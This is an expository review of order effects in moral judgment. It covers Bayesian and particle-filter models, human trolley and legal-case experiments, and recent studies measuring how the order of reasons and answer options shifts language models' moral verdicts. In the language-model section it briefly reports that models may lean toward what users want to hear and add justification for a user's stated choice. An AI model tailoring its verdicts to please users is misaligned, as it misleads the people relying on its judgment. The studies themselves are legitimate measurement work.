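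The same thing can happen with moral rules. A learner might start with even odds on rules A and B and compute the correct probabilities after the first case. It then draws a few copies of the rules according to those probabilities, discards the probabilities, and uses later cases only to reweight the copies. If Ana's "wrong" comes first, rule A ends with an average probability of 0.9, the exact Bayesian answer, however many copies the learner keeps. The table shows what happens if Carla's "acceptable" comes first.

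| Copies kept | Average final probability of rule A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.89 |
| Exact Bayesian | 0.90 |

With one copy, the learner drops rule A nine times out of ten, and the two "wrong" labels that follow can't bring it back. With a hundred copies, about ten copies of rule A remain, and the later labels give them most of the weight. The one-copy learner therefore shows a primacy effect, even though every step before the sampling follows Bayes' rule exactly.

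### Comparing particle filters with people

Anderson and Matessa varied the order in which participants studied 16 items, each with four two-valued features. The first eight items emphasized the first two features in one order and the last two in the other. Participants then saw all 16 items on one sheet of paper and divided them into two groups of eight.

Of the 40 people, 25 (62.5%) divided the items by one of the features emphasized early on, including 11 of the 20 who saw the first order and 14 of the 20 who saw the second. Sanborn and colleagues ran three versions of the model on the same orders. A filter with one particle showed the effect 63% of the time, and a filter with 100 particles showed it 52% of the time. Anderson's original method, which assigns each new item to the most probable group and never changes that assignment, showed it every time.

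The match between 62.5% and 63% is weak evidence, because a sample of 40 people is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 47% to 76%. The experiment rules out Anderson's method, but it can't reliably distinguish one particle from 100. It also can't reliably distinguish one particle from no order effect if we assume that everyone picks one of the four features at random, which would give 50%. Sanborn and colleagues call the human result significant, presumably because they assume a lower chance rate, since people could also divide the items in other ways. The items also had no labels, so participants were inventing categories instead of learning someone else's.

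Experiments by Smith and Minda, in which people did learn labeled categories, provide better evidence. In some of them, each category included one exception that looked more like the members of the other category, much as Carla's acceptable borrowing looks like the two wrong ones. People tended to misclassify the exceptions at first and get them right later, though they made the change at different times. Anderson's method keeps its first grouping of an exception, so no individual run reproduced the change. The one-particle filter did reproduce it, because it sometimes puts an exception in its own group by chance. It also fitted the data better than Anderson's method under all 80 parameter settings. But these experiments presented the examples in random order, so they support the sampling mechanism without measuring an order effect.

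It is debatable how rational a one-particle learner is. A particle filter is mathematically guaranteed to approach the correct answer as the number of particles grows, but the model that described people best has only one. The defense is that memory and effort are limited, so a crude sample may be the best use of them. Icard (2014), in *Toward Boundedly Rational Analysis*, argues for making this trade-off between accuracy and resources explicit and shows by simulation that it can account for the results of Sanborn and colleagues, though he also raises new obstacles. Modelers also choose other settings, and Abbott and Griffiths, in *Exploring the Influence of Particle Filter Parameters on Order Effects*, study how a filter's settings influence order effects in causal learning. Because so many settings can be adjusted, a good fit to one experiment is fairly weak support for a model.

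Particle filters of this kind also explain primacy more naturally than they explain the recency in the plane experiments, so they can't replace the belief-adjustment model. Both could be right about different tasks. A person weighing clues about one plane needs only a running number, but someone learning a rule has to remember a candidate rule between examples.

An experiment could teach people an invented community's rule about borrowing through cases like Ana's, Ben's and Carla's, shown in different orders, and then ask each person about several new cases. If Carla's case came first, the belief-adjustment model would predict a belief in rule A of about 0.81 for everyone. A model with one particle per person would predict that about 10% of people follow rule A and 90% follow rule B. A group average of 0.5 could come from 100 undecided people, or from 50 who learned rule A and 50 who learned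 rule B, so the experimenter would also need to check whether each person's verdicts consistently fit one rule.

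## Order effects in human moral judgment

Psychologists and philosophers usually test order effects in moral judgment by having participants judge two or more dilemmas without being told which answers are right. These experiments test spontaneous judgment, not learning a rule from labeled cases. Some also ask participants at the end which general principle they accept. If the order of the dilemmas changes that answer, this is the closest result in this research to order changing the rule a learner infers.

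### The standard experiment

Most of the experiments use versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway train is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to stop the train is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Both acts kill one person and save five, yet most people approve of diverting the train and disapprove of pushing the man.

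Half of the participants judge Switch and then Push, and the other half judge Push and then Switch. The experimenter compares each dilemma's ratings when it comes first with its ratings when it comes second. The belief-adjustment model doesn't apply directly, because it describes how a person updates a belief about a single claim, and here each dilemma raises its own question.

*Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2011) reviews earlier results of this kind. In a 2008 study by Lanteri and colleagues, 94% of participants accepted diverting the train when they judged Switch first, but only 78% did when they judged Push first. Nearly the same share accepted pushing the man in both orders (46% and 48%).

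### Professional philosophers

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found order effects of about the same size in professional philosophers as in two comparison groups. For example, 73% of the philosophers gave Switch and a Push-type case the same rating if the Push-type case came first, compared with 54% if Switch came first. Besides trolley cases, the study used pairs about moral luck, such as drunk driving that kills someone or harms nobody, and pairs that contrasted causing harm with allowing it, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person or failing to offer one's own.

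For their follow-up, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch and either Push or Trapdoor. In Trapdoor, a lever drops a person into the train's path. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

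| Dilemma | Average rating when judged first | Average rating when judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Each dilemma's rating moved toward the rating of the dilemma before it, and the rating of Switch moved by far the most. The shifts were not detectably smaller among philosophers, and the study was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small difference.

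Half of the participants were asked to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and thinking about how they would respond to other versions of the case. They couldn't answer for at least 15 seconds. These instructions didn't detectably reduce the order effect, but participants don't seem to have ignored them. The median time spent on the first dilemma rose from 49 to 98 seconds, and the share who gave both dilemmas the same rating fell from 54% to 39%.

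Among the philosophers, 77% said they already knew the trolley problem and the principle it illustrates, and 40% said they had held a stable opinion on it. Neither group showed a smaller order effect than the other philosophers. Professors who specialized in ethics also showed an order effect: 26% gave both dilemmas the same rating when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. For all other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The comparison included only 99 specialists and the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant, so these results don't show that expertise makes the effect larger.

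### Why Switch moves more than Push

Wiegmann and colleagues noticed that in the earlier studies, judgments shifted only for acts that people usually accept, and only when those acts came after one that people usually reject. To test this pattern, they had 50 participants rate five ways of saving three railroad workers, each leading to one person's death. Half rated the acts from most to least accepted, and the other half rated them in reverse order. Another 100 people rated one act each to provide a baseline. The scale ran from 1 (the agent should not act at all) to 6 (he absolutely should).

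| Act | Rated alone | Series starting with Switch | Series starting with Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a man off a bridge | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Drop a person through a trapdoor | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Block the track with a train that has a person inside | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Block the track with an empty train that runs over a person | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Divert the runaway train (Switch) | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

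People who started with Switch gave ratings close to the baseline throughout. Those who started with Push rated the other four acts much lower, and the average for Switch fell from approval to disapproval. The average for Push was the same in both orders.

This happened because disapproval carried over from one act to the next much more often than approval did. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting Push, only three had changed to approval by the time they reached Switch. Of the 17 who began by accepting Switch, 11 had changed to disapproval by the time they reached Push.

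The trapdoor case didn't quite fit the pattern. Its baseline rating was slightly below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so people didn't usually accept the act, but its rating still fell after Push. Wiegmann and colleagues concluded that an act only has to be less objectionable than the one before it for its rating to shift.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger sample suggests that the asymmetry is a matter of degree. People rated Push and Trapdoor as bad, but less bad after Switch, so approval can carry over too. An experiment with 25 people in each order would detect an effect as small as the one for Push only about one time in ten, so the identical averages in the smaller study don't prove that order has no effect on Push.

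### What carries over

A desire to be consistent could explain why people who have just condemned killing one person to save several in Push are reluctant to approve of it in Switch a minute later. But it doesn't explain why people who have approved of Switch don't feel equally obliged to approve of Push.

Wiegmann and Okan (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, tested several explanations in a series of experiments, using the same six-point scale. In one experiment, some participants read Push without judging it, then judged Switch. Their ratings of Switch fell about as much as those of people who had judged both. People can therefore show the effect even when they have given no earlier answer to defend, although they may have formed a private opinion while reading.

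Another explanation is that Push is upsetting and the feeling might linger, making the next act seem worse. Participants gave Switch an average rating of 4.02 when they judged it alone and 3.28 when they judged it after Push. Others first read a story about incest or a news report about parents who neglected their baby for an online game, and neither story lowered the rating of Switch. So an unpleasant story isn't enough to lower the rating, though these stories may not have produced the same emotion as Push.

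Push might also bring a principle to mind, such as "Do not kill", which people then apply to the next case. Wiegmann and Okan looked for a similar effect in the other direction. They asked participants to justify their judgment of Switch before going on, and in a separate experiment began with a case designed to suggest the principle "Save the greater number". Neither change affected the later ratings. Perhaps no principle carries over, or perhaps a prohibition on killing influences people more than a principle about saving lives.

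The most informative experiment varied how many people the push would save. The rating of Switch afterward was clearly lower than the baseline of 4.40 when the push saved three people, but it was 4.26, indistinguishable from the baseline, when the push saved nobody. Pushing a man to his death for no benefit is surely worse than pushing him to save three people, so the effect can't depend only on how bad the first act is. The first case apparently has to involve a trade of lives, as Switch does. A case about a doctor who takes a healthy person's organs to save three patients also lowered the rating of Switch, though less than Push did.

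These results fit the idea, developed by Wiegmann and the psychologist Michael Waldmann in 2014, that people transfer their view of one case's causal structure to the next. In Push, the only causal path from the act to the rescue runs through the man's death. In Switch, diverting the train saves the five and, as a separate effect, kills one person. Someone who has just thought about Push may focus on the path from the act to the death in Switch. Thinking about Switch first has less effect on judgments of Push, because anyone who follows the path to the rescue in Push already has to consider the death. A push that saves nobody has no rescue to match with the one in Switch, so there is less to transfer.

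### Legal cases that move apart

In all of these experiments, any judgment that shifted moved toward the judgment of the previous case. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) found shifts both toward and away from the previous judgment. Its five studies had a total of 1,023 participants, nearly all without legal training.

The first study had 199 people decide whether a hospital could lawfully let a patient end his life on its premises so that others could receive his organs. In one version the patient had multiple sclerosis, and in the other he had long-term depression. In a pattern that resembles the trolley results, 62% granted the multiple sclerosis patient's request when they decided his case first, but only 39% did after deciding the depression case.

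The next study used two shipwreck cases. In the apprentice case, two starving sailors secretly agree to kill and eat the youngest member of the crew. In the captain case, all three draw lots, and the captain loses and accepts the result. Participants decided whether the survivors were guilty of murder and rated how reasonable their defense was, from 0 to 100. The rating for the apprentice case was 51.5 when it came first and 36.2 when it followed the more acceptable captain case, a shift away from the previous judgment. In a third study, which repeated the result, 71% of participants who saw only the apprentice case convicted the survivors, compared with 92% of those who had decided the captain case first.

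This counts against a desire for consistency as the general explanation. It seems to fit better with the explanation that the captain case makes salient that the sailors could have drawn lots. But when a prosecutor pointed this out in a short speech, only 75% convicted, not significantly more than in the control group. In a fourth study, people who discussed the apprentice case in groups convicted at the same rate as people who judged it alone. Perhaps the speech was too brief and the groups talked about other things, but the salience explanation has failed both tests.

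Another possibility is that people become stricter after ruling on one death, whatever they decided. The averages from the first two studies suggest this, because all four cases received a lower average rating when judged second than when judged first, though only two of the differences were statistically significant. Increased strictness would make the multiple sclerosis case appear to move toward the case before it and the apprentice case appear to move away. A control group could test this by first judging an unrelated case about a death. Increased strictness wouldn't explain the trolley results, because Push and Trapdoor received milder ratings when judged second.

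### The updating objection

Critics of moral intuition have argued that if the order of cases influences our intuitions, we shouldn't rely on them. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, reply that this argument confuses two kinds of effect. Experimenters measure updating effects by recording a judgment as each case arrives, and genuine ordering effects by recording judgments after people have seen all the cases. Updating can be reasonable, because judging one case may give someone a reason that bears on the next. The evidence for ordering effects in the strict sense is weak. Horne and Livengood add that if such effects made a source of belief unreliable, we would also have to distrust perception, memory, testimony and deliberate reasoning.

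Updating effects are not order effects as defined earlier, because only people who rate Switch second have already seen Push when they rate it.

A small calculation shows how much updating could explain. Suppose someone gives equal probability to three principles:

- It is acceptable to kill one person to save more.
- It is acceptable if the death is a side effect, but wrong if the death is the means.
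- It is always wrong.

This person treats gut reactions as evidence. Push feels wrong to them and Switch feels acceptable. Their reaction to Push agrees with the correct principle 90% of the time, but their weaker reaction to Switch agrees only 60% of the time.

If this person judges Switch first, the probability that diverting the train is wrong is 0.4 / (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.25. If they have already judged Push, it is 0.36 / (0.06 + 0.54 + 0.36), or about 0.38. The probability that pushing is wrong hardly changes, at 0.95 if Push comes first and 0.94 if it comes second. Bayes' rule produces the same kind of asymmetry as the experiments because the stronger reaction influences the weaker one more than the reverse. After judging both cases, however, this person reaches the same probabilities in either order. De Barros (2021) describes a related Bayesian model, in which order effects arise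 because each question leads respondents to reflect on their own beliefs.

Schwitzgebel accepts that most studies don't rule out learning, particularly if their participants are new to the dilemmas. But he doubts that many philosophers learned anything in a brief experiment that would justify changing their minds about whether Switch and Push are equivalent. He also agrees that a source of belief can be trustworthy despite some order effects, depending on how large and how common they are. He is concerned that philosophers' judgments are unstable, even if no single experiment changes them permanently.

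The reply is fairly convincing for philosophers who know both dilemmas. In the calculation, someone who has already taken both reactions into account has nothing left to update on, so order shouldn't matter. Yet philosophers who reported familiarity or a stable opinion showed the usual order effect. A defender of updating could say that people forget reasons they once knew, and that Push reminds them of one. That is possible, but the explanation is then hard to distinguish from salience or causal transfer.

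### If people could reconsider both cases

A direct test would show participants both dilemmas again, side by side, and let them change either answer, since the explanations predict different results. Wiegmann and colleagues' computer program prevented people from changing earlier ratings, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

If people are updating, those who judged Switch first should judge it more harshly after seeing Push, because Push gives them a reason to. In the calculation, their probability that Switch is wrong would rise from 0.25 to 0.38, and the difference between the two orders would disappear. Causal transfer predicts much the same, provided that thinking about Push still influences how people see Switch when the two are side by side.

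A lingering emotion would fade during a break, so the people who judged Push first should then disapprove of Switch less. The difference between the groups would disappear again, but at the lower level of disapproval. If people mainly want to be consistent with their first answer, the difference should remain, since the two groups started with different answers. An experimenter would therefore need to record both whether the difference disappeared and which group changed its ratings.

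Updating and causal transfer would still be hard to tell apart. An experimenter could explain to participants how Push can draw attention to the victim, then ask whether they stand by their rating of Switch. Participants who had learned a reason should stand by it, while those whose attention had shifted might want to revise it. The test would be imperfect, because noticing a neglected victim can itself be a good reason to change one's mind.

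### Shifts in general principles

Schwitzgebel and Cushman took one measurement after participants had seen all the cases, asking them about the Doctrine of the Double Effect. In their wording, the doctrine is that using one person's death as a means of saving others is worse than killing one person as a side effect. It is a common reason for condemning Push but not Switch. People who see Push first tend to rate the two alike, so they should find the doctrine less appealing afterward.

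In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw the Push-type case first. Both groups had seen the same cases by then, so updating on the dilemmas can't easily explain the difference. In the calculation, the second principle, which is close to this doctrine, ends with a probability of 0.56 in either order.

The order of cases also influenced philosophers' views on a principle about moral luck, but not on one about causing and allowing harm. For non-philosophers, it influenced views on the second principle but not the first. In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman failed to replicate the main result. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine 59% of the time if Switch came first and 62% if it came second. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 12 points in the unexpected direction to 6 in the expected one, which excludes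 an effect as large as the earlier 16 points.

However, the follow-up differed from the original study in that participants judged two unrelated dilemmas about risk before the question about the doctrine, and half of them were told to reflect. Only 66 philosophers who didn't know of the earlier research took part in conditions close to the original, too few to settle the matter. A shift in principles may occur in some circumstances, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for shifts in judgments of individual cases.

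Andow (2019), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, studied judgments about what counts for or against an act, which fall between verdicts and principles. In the last of three experiments on order, 93% of those who saw Switch first agreed that saving five people was at least one moral reason to divert the train, compared with 75% of those who saw Push first. Agreement that the one death was a reason against diverting it also fell, from 90% to 78%. If people had moved from a rule about saving lives to a rule against killing, agreement with the reason against should have risen. Part of the change may therefore be a general reluctance to agree with statements after reading Push. Still, in all three experiments agreement with the reason in favor fell further than agreement with the reason against, and the difference between the two drops came close to statistical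 significance each time.

Even a reliable shift in principles would not be quite the same as order changing the rule people induce from a given set of verdicts, because the participants supply the verdicts themselves. Someone who sees Push first may judge that pushing is wrong and diverting is nearly as wrong, while someone who sees Switch first may judge that diverting is acceptable and pushing is wrong. The order would then have changed the data before any rule learning began, so even a learner who ignored order completely would draw different principles from the two sets of verdicts.

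The experiment proposed earlier, in which people learn an invented community's rule from labeled cases, would avoid this problem because everyone would receive the same verdicts.

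## Moral cases put to language models in different orders

A limited search of preprints found no study that teaches a language model an invented rule from labeled moral cases presented in different orders. The closest large study varied the order of the reasons for and against a single act. It found a clear order effect on the moral verdicts of recent models, but only when the reasons came in separate messages.

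### One reason for and one against

In a study published in June 2026, Tennant and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, took 200 short dilemmas from an existing collection, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI system might face. Each dilemma has a proposed act, one reason for it and one against it. In one, someone on a small budget finds cheap supplies for a charity event at a dollar store, then notices that sweatshops made them. Buying the supplies would help the event but also support unethical labor.

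A program played the user. In half the conversations, it gave both reasons in its first message. In the other half, it gave one reason, waited for the model's reply and then gave the other. Either reason could come first, and every conversation ended with the question "So what do I do?"

The study also varied whether the user gave no opinion, leaned toward the act or leaned against it. After the two reasons, the user added nothing, a relevant new fact or small talk. The fact and the small talk each appeared in either normal type or capitals, which made five possible endings. This makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 60 conversations per dilemma, or 12,000 per model. The four models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, for a total of 48,000 conversations.

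The models answered in their own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated each answer on a nine-step scale from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). Its input included the scenario, the proposed act and the answer, but not the order of the reasons. On a sample of 50 answers per model, Gemini's ratings exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time, while two human raters matched each other 94% of the time.

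Reordering the reasons reversed the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. On average, the ratings moved toward the reason that came second, which is a recency effect. The table converts the study's estimates into odds ratios, which show how many times higher the odds of a more favorable rating were when the reason for the act came second instead of first.

| Model | Reasons in separate messages | Both reasons in one message |
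|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.66 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.64 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.55 | 1.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.48 | 1.04 |

The figures for separate messages are all clearly distinguishable from 1, but none of those for a single message are. If Gemini 3.1 Pro were evenly split on a dilemma, a factor of 1.66 would mean a 56% chance of a favorable answer when the reason in favor of the act came last, and a 44% chance when the reason against it came last.

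These averages include many conversations in which the user later added a relevant new fact, which often outweighed the original reasons. An appendix compares the ratings from just before that addition. At that point, with the reasons in separate messages, the factor was between about 2 and 3.8 for the Gemini and GPT models, and highest for the dilemmas about AI systems. For Claude, it was about 1.5 and not statistically significant. So order probably has a larger influence right after the model has received both reasons than the table suggests.

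### How much of this is due to order

Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation once, so they couldn't measure how often a model would have changed its recommendation without any reordering. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) give a rough idea of this noise in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They ran 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong through four models, three times per model with an identical prompt. At least one of the three verdicts differed for 4% of the dilemmas with GPT-4.1 and 13% with DeepSeek V3, so two runs chosen at random would disagree on roughly 3% to 9% of dilemmas.

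Those models were older, faced other dilemmas, and ran at a setting that allows more random variation. But the conversations in the study by Tennant and colleagues were longer, and a small difference in a model's first reply can affect the rest of the conversation. A sizable part of the 13% to 22% could therefore be noise.

The reversals also went in both directions. With a factor of 1.55, Gemini 2.5 Pro's net shift toward the later reason could be at most about 11 cases in 100, but it reversed its recommendation in 22 cases in 100. If the statistical model fits, at least a quarter of these reversals favored the earlier reason. The average recency effect is a safer finding than the reversal rate, because noise alone can cause reversals but would not favor either reason.

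The average effect may not come from order alone. When the reasons are presented one at a time, the model replies to the first before receiving the second, and its reply depends on which reason came first. The two final prompts therefore differ in the text of that reply as well as in the order of the reasons.

One published conversation illustrates the problem. A user has discovered "certain facts" about a resort's managers and asks Claude whether to expose them. The user first argues against it by saying that they could simply continue enjoying the vacation. Claude calls this a weak argument and asks what the practices are. The user's second message says that the managers are exploiting local people and destroying the environment, and Claude tells the user to act. The second reason carries a lot of weight partly because it answers Claude's question.

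A scripted reply such as "I see, go on" after the first reason would remove this difference. The study scripted the first reply in the conversations where the user had an opinion, but the model then responded freely to that opinion before it received the second reason.

Another explanation, which Tennant and colleagues mention, is that the later message hints at what the user wants to hear. Even a weak hint could be enough. Suppose users give the reason for acting last 56% of the time when they want to act and 44% of the time when they don't. A model that went along with the user's likely preference would then produce a factor of about 1.6 between the two orders.

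The data on user opinions count against this as a full explanation. Claude showed the recency effect even though its recommendations didn't change significantly when users said outright which way they leaned. With GPT-5.4 Pro, changing the user's opinion from against to in favor multiplied the odds of a more favorable rating by 1.6, about the same as reordering the reasons did. A hint should have less influence than an explicit statement. (The users stated their opinions early on, however, so later messages may have diluted the effect.)

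When the reason against the act came last, separating the two reasons lowered support for the act in all four models, compared with giving both in one message. When the reason in favor came last, separating them clearly raised support only in Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. For Claude, about 85% of the order effect came from conversations that ended with the reason against. Claude may give late objections more weight than late encouragement, but the same numbers would result if it had an ordinary recency effect and also generally became more cautious in longer conversations.

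Whatever its cause, the effect concerns reasons rather than labeled cases. A model could give too much weight to the latest reason in a conversation and still learn the same rule about borrowing, regardless of the order in which it sees the cases of Ana, Ben and Carla.

### The order of the answers

The models in that study weren't shown a list of answer options, so a preference for the first or last option couldn't have influenced their recommendations. Many other studies of moral judgment do list the options, and reordering them can reverse a verdict on the same moral question.

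In *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* (2024), Zhou, Guo and colleagues gave twelve models 1,367 questions, each with two possible actions labeled A and B. They swapped the text of the two actions, the two letters, or the two whole lines. These swaps detect different biases, because a model that always picks the first line will look consistent when only the letters are swapped, and a model that always picks B will look consistent when the whole lines are swapped. On ambiguous dilemmas, Llama-2-13B tended to answer B whatever the action, and its consistency score differed by almost 80 percentage points between these two swaps. The average score for all models was 60.7% on ambiguous dilemmas and 84.8% on clear ones.

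Newer models still have such biases. In Huang's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off was about 21 percentage points less likely to choose an option when it was printed first. The larger position effects in other Claude models also favored the last option, while both Gemini models favored the first. Some of these directions reversed when Huang changed the answer labels, so they aren't fixed traits. Maximum reasoning reduced the position effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 13 points to 2, but the model's bias toward a particular answer word remained.

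Huang found that these biases almost disappear on dilemmas where a model strongly favors one answer, and are largest where it has almost no preference. The results of Zhou and colleagues fit this, as do those of van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who found that small changes to the text were more likely to flip a verdict if it already varied across identical runs. A model can therefore look insensitive to order when it is tested mostly on easy moral cases.

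The order of the model's own output also affects its verdicts. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it, 22.8% of the verdicts changed, well above the noise level of about 8%. The prompt added no moral information, but the model had already written an explanation when it gave its verdict. This supports the suspicion that the model's first reply contributes to the recency effect in conversations.

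### Studies that come close

Most evaluations of moral judgment prevent one case from influencing another. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) collected 60 answers per scenario from each of 22 models and ran each scenario in its own session to avoid contamination. Separate sessions make sense for measuring a model's view of each case, but they make order effects impossible to observe.

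Researchers have also given models the trolley problem many times, usually one dilemma at a time. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested seven wordings of the trolley dilemma and four of the footbridge dilemma. One wording reversed the answer options from "Yes or No" to "No or Yes". Another described the situation in full instead of beginning "You know the Trolley Problem", because naming the problem may prompt a stock answer from training. The same limited search found no study that gave models Switch and Push in both orders and compared the results with people's.

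*Do large language models rank moral values?* comes somewhat closer, because each prompt contains two wrongful acts and the model must choose the worse one. The study presented each pair in both orders to cancel out position effects. Since the model compares the acts directly, the results don't show whether judging one act changes its later judgment of the other.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) had models judge a sequence of related cases about patients who smoked, drank, used drugs or ate badly, and who had or hadn't changed their behavior. In the main experiment, a model judged all of these combinations in one conversation. In a control, each question came in a separate prompt with no memory of earlier ones. For two of the responsibility ratings, the average differences between the formats were 0.21 and 0.15 points, in opposite directions and with no consistent pattern. Separate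 prompts remove the influence of both earlier cases and earlier answers about the same case, so the two effects could have partly canceled out. The comparison also can't show whether a different order would have changed the ratings.

*Think Before You Lie* (2026), a paper on honesty dilemmas, lists among its limitations that it didn't test whether answers change when dilemmas appear as few-shot examples or in a longer sequence. It also cites Parducci's 1968 finding that people often judge a bad deed less serious if they have just read about a worse one.

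Other studies use labeled moral cases or learned norms for different purposes. *Right vs. Right* (2024) gave models one, five or ten solved dilemmas and separately reversed the order of the two actions in a question. In *Reading the Room* (2026), Wynn, Satija and colleagues tested whether a model could learn an invented norm from a community that refused to help anyone who broke it. The norms were arbitrary style rules, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble", so a model couldn't know them from training. Models given only a record of the last ten interactions mostly failed to learn the norm. Models given extra help inferring it often also copied the community's meaningless habits.

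An experimenter could adapt this design to invented rules about borrowing and vary the order of the labeled cases. In one example, a model wrote down a rule that included the real norm and three irrelevant habits, which shows how to compare a learned rule with the correct one.

### What to expect from labeled moral cases

Indirect evidence suggests that shuffling a short list of labeled cases would have little effect on verdicts about clear-cut cases. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 labeled examples before asking about cases from ETHICS, a set of mostly clear-cut everyday situations. In some prompts, every example had the same label. Those prompts therefore ended with that label, so a model strongly biased toward the last label should have given it more often.

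GPT-4.1 showed little sign of favoring the label used in its examples. With only "unacceptable" examples, the share of unacceptable acts it recognized rose only from 98.1% to 98.2%. That share had almost no room to rise, so the condition with only "acceptable" examples is more informative. There, a pull toward "acceptable" should have made the model condemn fewer borderline acts, and more of its remaining condemnations should have been correct. Instead, the correct share fell by about 1 point, from 92.5% to 91.4%.

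Labeled examples can make a model less sensitive to the order of the answers. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo labeled examples, its consistency when they swapped the answers rose from 54% to 79% on ambiguous dilemmas and from 78% to 98% on clear ones. The examples may only have taught it the answer format. These results don't show that its verdicts were insensitive to the order of the examples.

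Tennant and colleagues found no significant average effect in their single-message condition, which resembles the usual few-shot prompt. Their data make a factor much above 1.2 unlikely in that condition. The frontier models in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* also showed little or no position effect when all the evidence came in one prompt. Neither result rules out a larger effect with labeled cases, which give the model a verdict word to copy. Opposite effects in different cases can also average to zero.

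Developers often write solved examples as earlier turns of a conversation, with each verdict written as the model's reply. If separate turns cause the recency effect, the same four cases should produce a larger order effect in this format than in a plain list. An experimenter could test this without changing the wording of the cases.

The borrowed calculator case is a much harder test than ETHICS. After two "wrong" labels and two "acceptable" ones, the examples favor neither rule A nor rule B, and the model may not strongly favor either verdict without them. Other kinds of order effect are largest near a tie, so the order of labeled cases is most likely to reverse a verdict here, either by changing the rule the model induces or by changing only the word it outputs.

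A yes/no verdict would probably be too crude to detect order effects in trolley sequences. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), all five models judged it permissible to divert the trolley and described their reasoning as utilitarian, meaning aimed at the best overall outcome. If a model almost always gives that verdict, seeing Push first can hardly change it. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its confidence as only 3 out of 5, so a numerical rating might reveal a shift that a yes/no verdict would miss. New dilemmas with the same structure would be better still, since the trolley problem appears many times in models' training data.

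### Comparing models with people

The sizes of the effects are hard to compare. People remember dilemmas they have read, so the 16-point difference in approval of Switch reported by Lanteri and colleagues is between two groups of people, and any opposite changes cancel out. An experimenter can give the same model both orders in fresh conversations and count every reversal, including those due to noise. The 13% to 22% for models is a rate of such reversals, so it measures something different from the human figure, even though the numbers are similar. *Do large language models rank moral values?* describes the question of whether such effects are larger in models than in people as unsettled.

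The direction of the effect depends on what the experimenter reorders. In most trolley experiments, people's judgment of the second dilemma moves toward their judgment of the first. Parducci's finding and one of the shipwreck cases show that it can also move away from the first. Models given two reasons about one act moved toward the second reason. This result is more like those of experiments in which people update a single belief, where recency effects are common. For example, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a study by Schreiner and colleagues in which people often gave the most recent outcome the most weight.

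Judging step by step seems to matter for both people and language models. Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model predicts recency when people give a judgment after each piece of mixed evidence, and the language models showed recency when they had to reply after each reason. Tennant and colleagues don't make this comparison, which is inferred from two separate lines of research, and it fits only half of their results. For a short list with one judgment at the end, the belief-adjustment model predicts either primacy or recency, but the language models showed no significant average effect.

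An experimenter can show a person one item at a time and ask for an opinion only at the end. A chat model normally answers every message, so when the study sent the reasons separately, it also had the model judge them separately. A follow-up could tell the model to reply only "Noted" until it has received both reasons. If the recency effect disappeared, the intermediate judgment would be its cause, as the belief-adjustment model would suggest. If the effect remained, the timing of the messages would be a better explanation.

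People's judgments of Switch also change more with order than their judgments of Push. No comparable result was found for models. If order affects a model more where it is less certain, a model that firmly approves of Switch but is uncertain about Push could show the opposite asymmetry, with its judgments of Push changing more. The asymmetry in Claude's responses to late objections is between two reasons within one dilemma rather than between two cases.

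There is little evidence that the order of cases changes people's general principles, since the shift in philosophers' views didn't replicate. There is none for models. A study could ask models about the Doctrine of the Double Effect after they judge both dilemmas. It should also record their verdicts, because a model's stated reasons can change to suit the conversation. Tennant and colleagues found that when users stated a preferred choice, models used more language justifying that choice.

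Even if order effects in models closely matched those in people, that wouldn't show that they have the same cause. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested four language models on 30 moral scenarios, and their ratings closely matched people's. The researchers then made small wording changes that altered the meaning. People considered it unethical to set traps for stray cats but ethical to set them for rats, whereas the models considered both unethical. The original match evidently didn't depend on the models making the same moral distinctions as people.

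Recency effects have many possible causes. A person may show them because they adjust a belief as each case arrives. A model can use the whole conversation when it answers, so it doesn't need to do this. It may instead give more weight to recent text, follow its own earlier reply or infer what the user wants. Tennant and colleagues suggest that transformers may also have difficulty tracking a situation as it changes.

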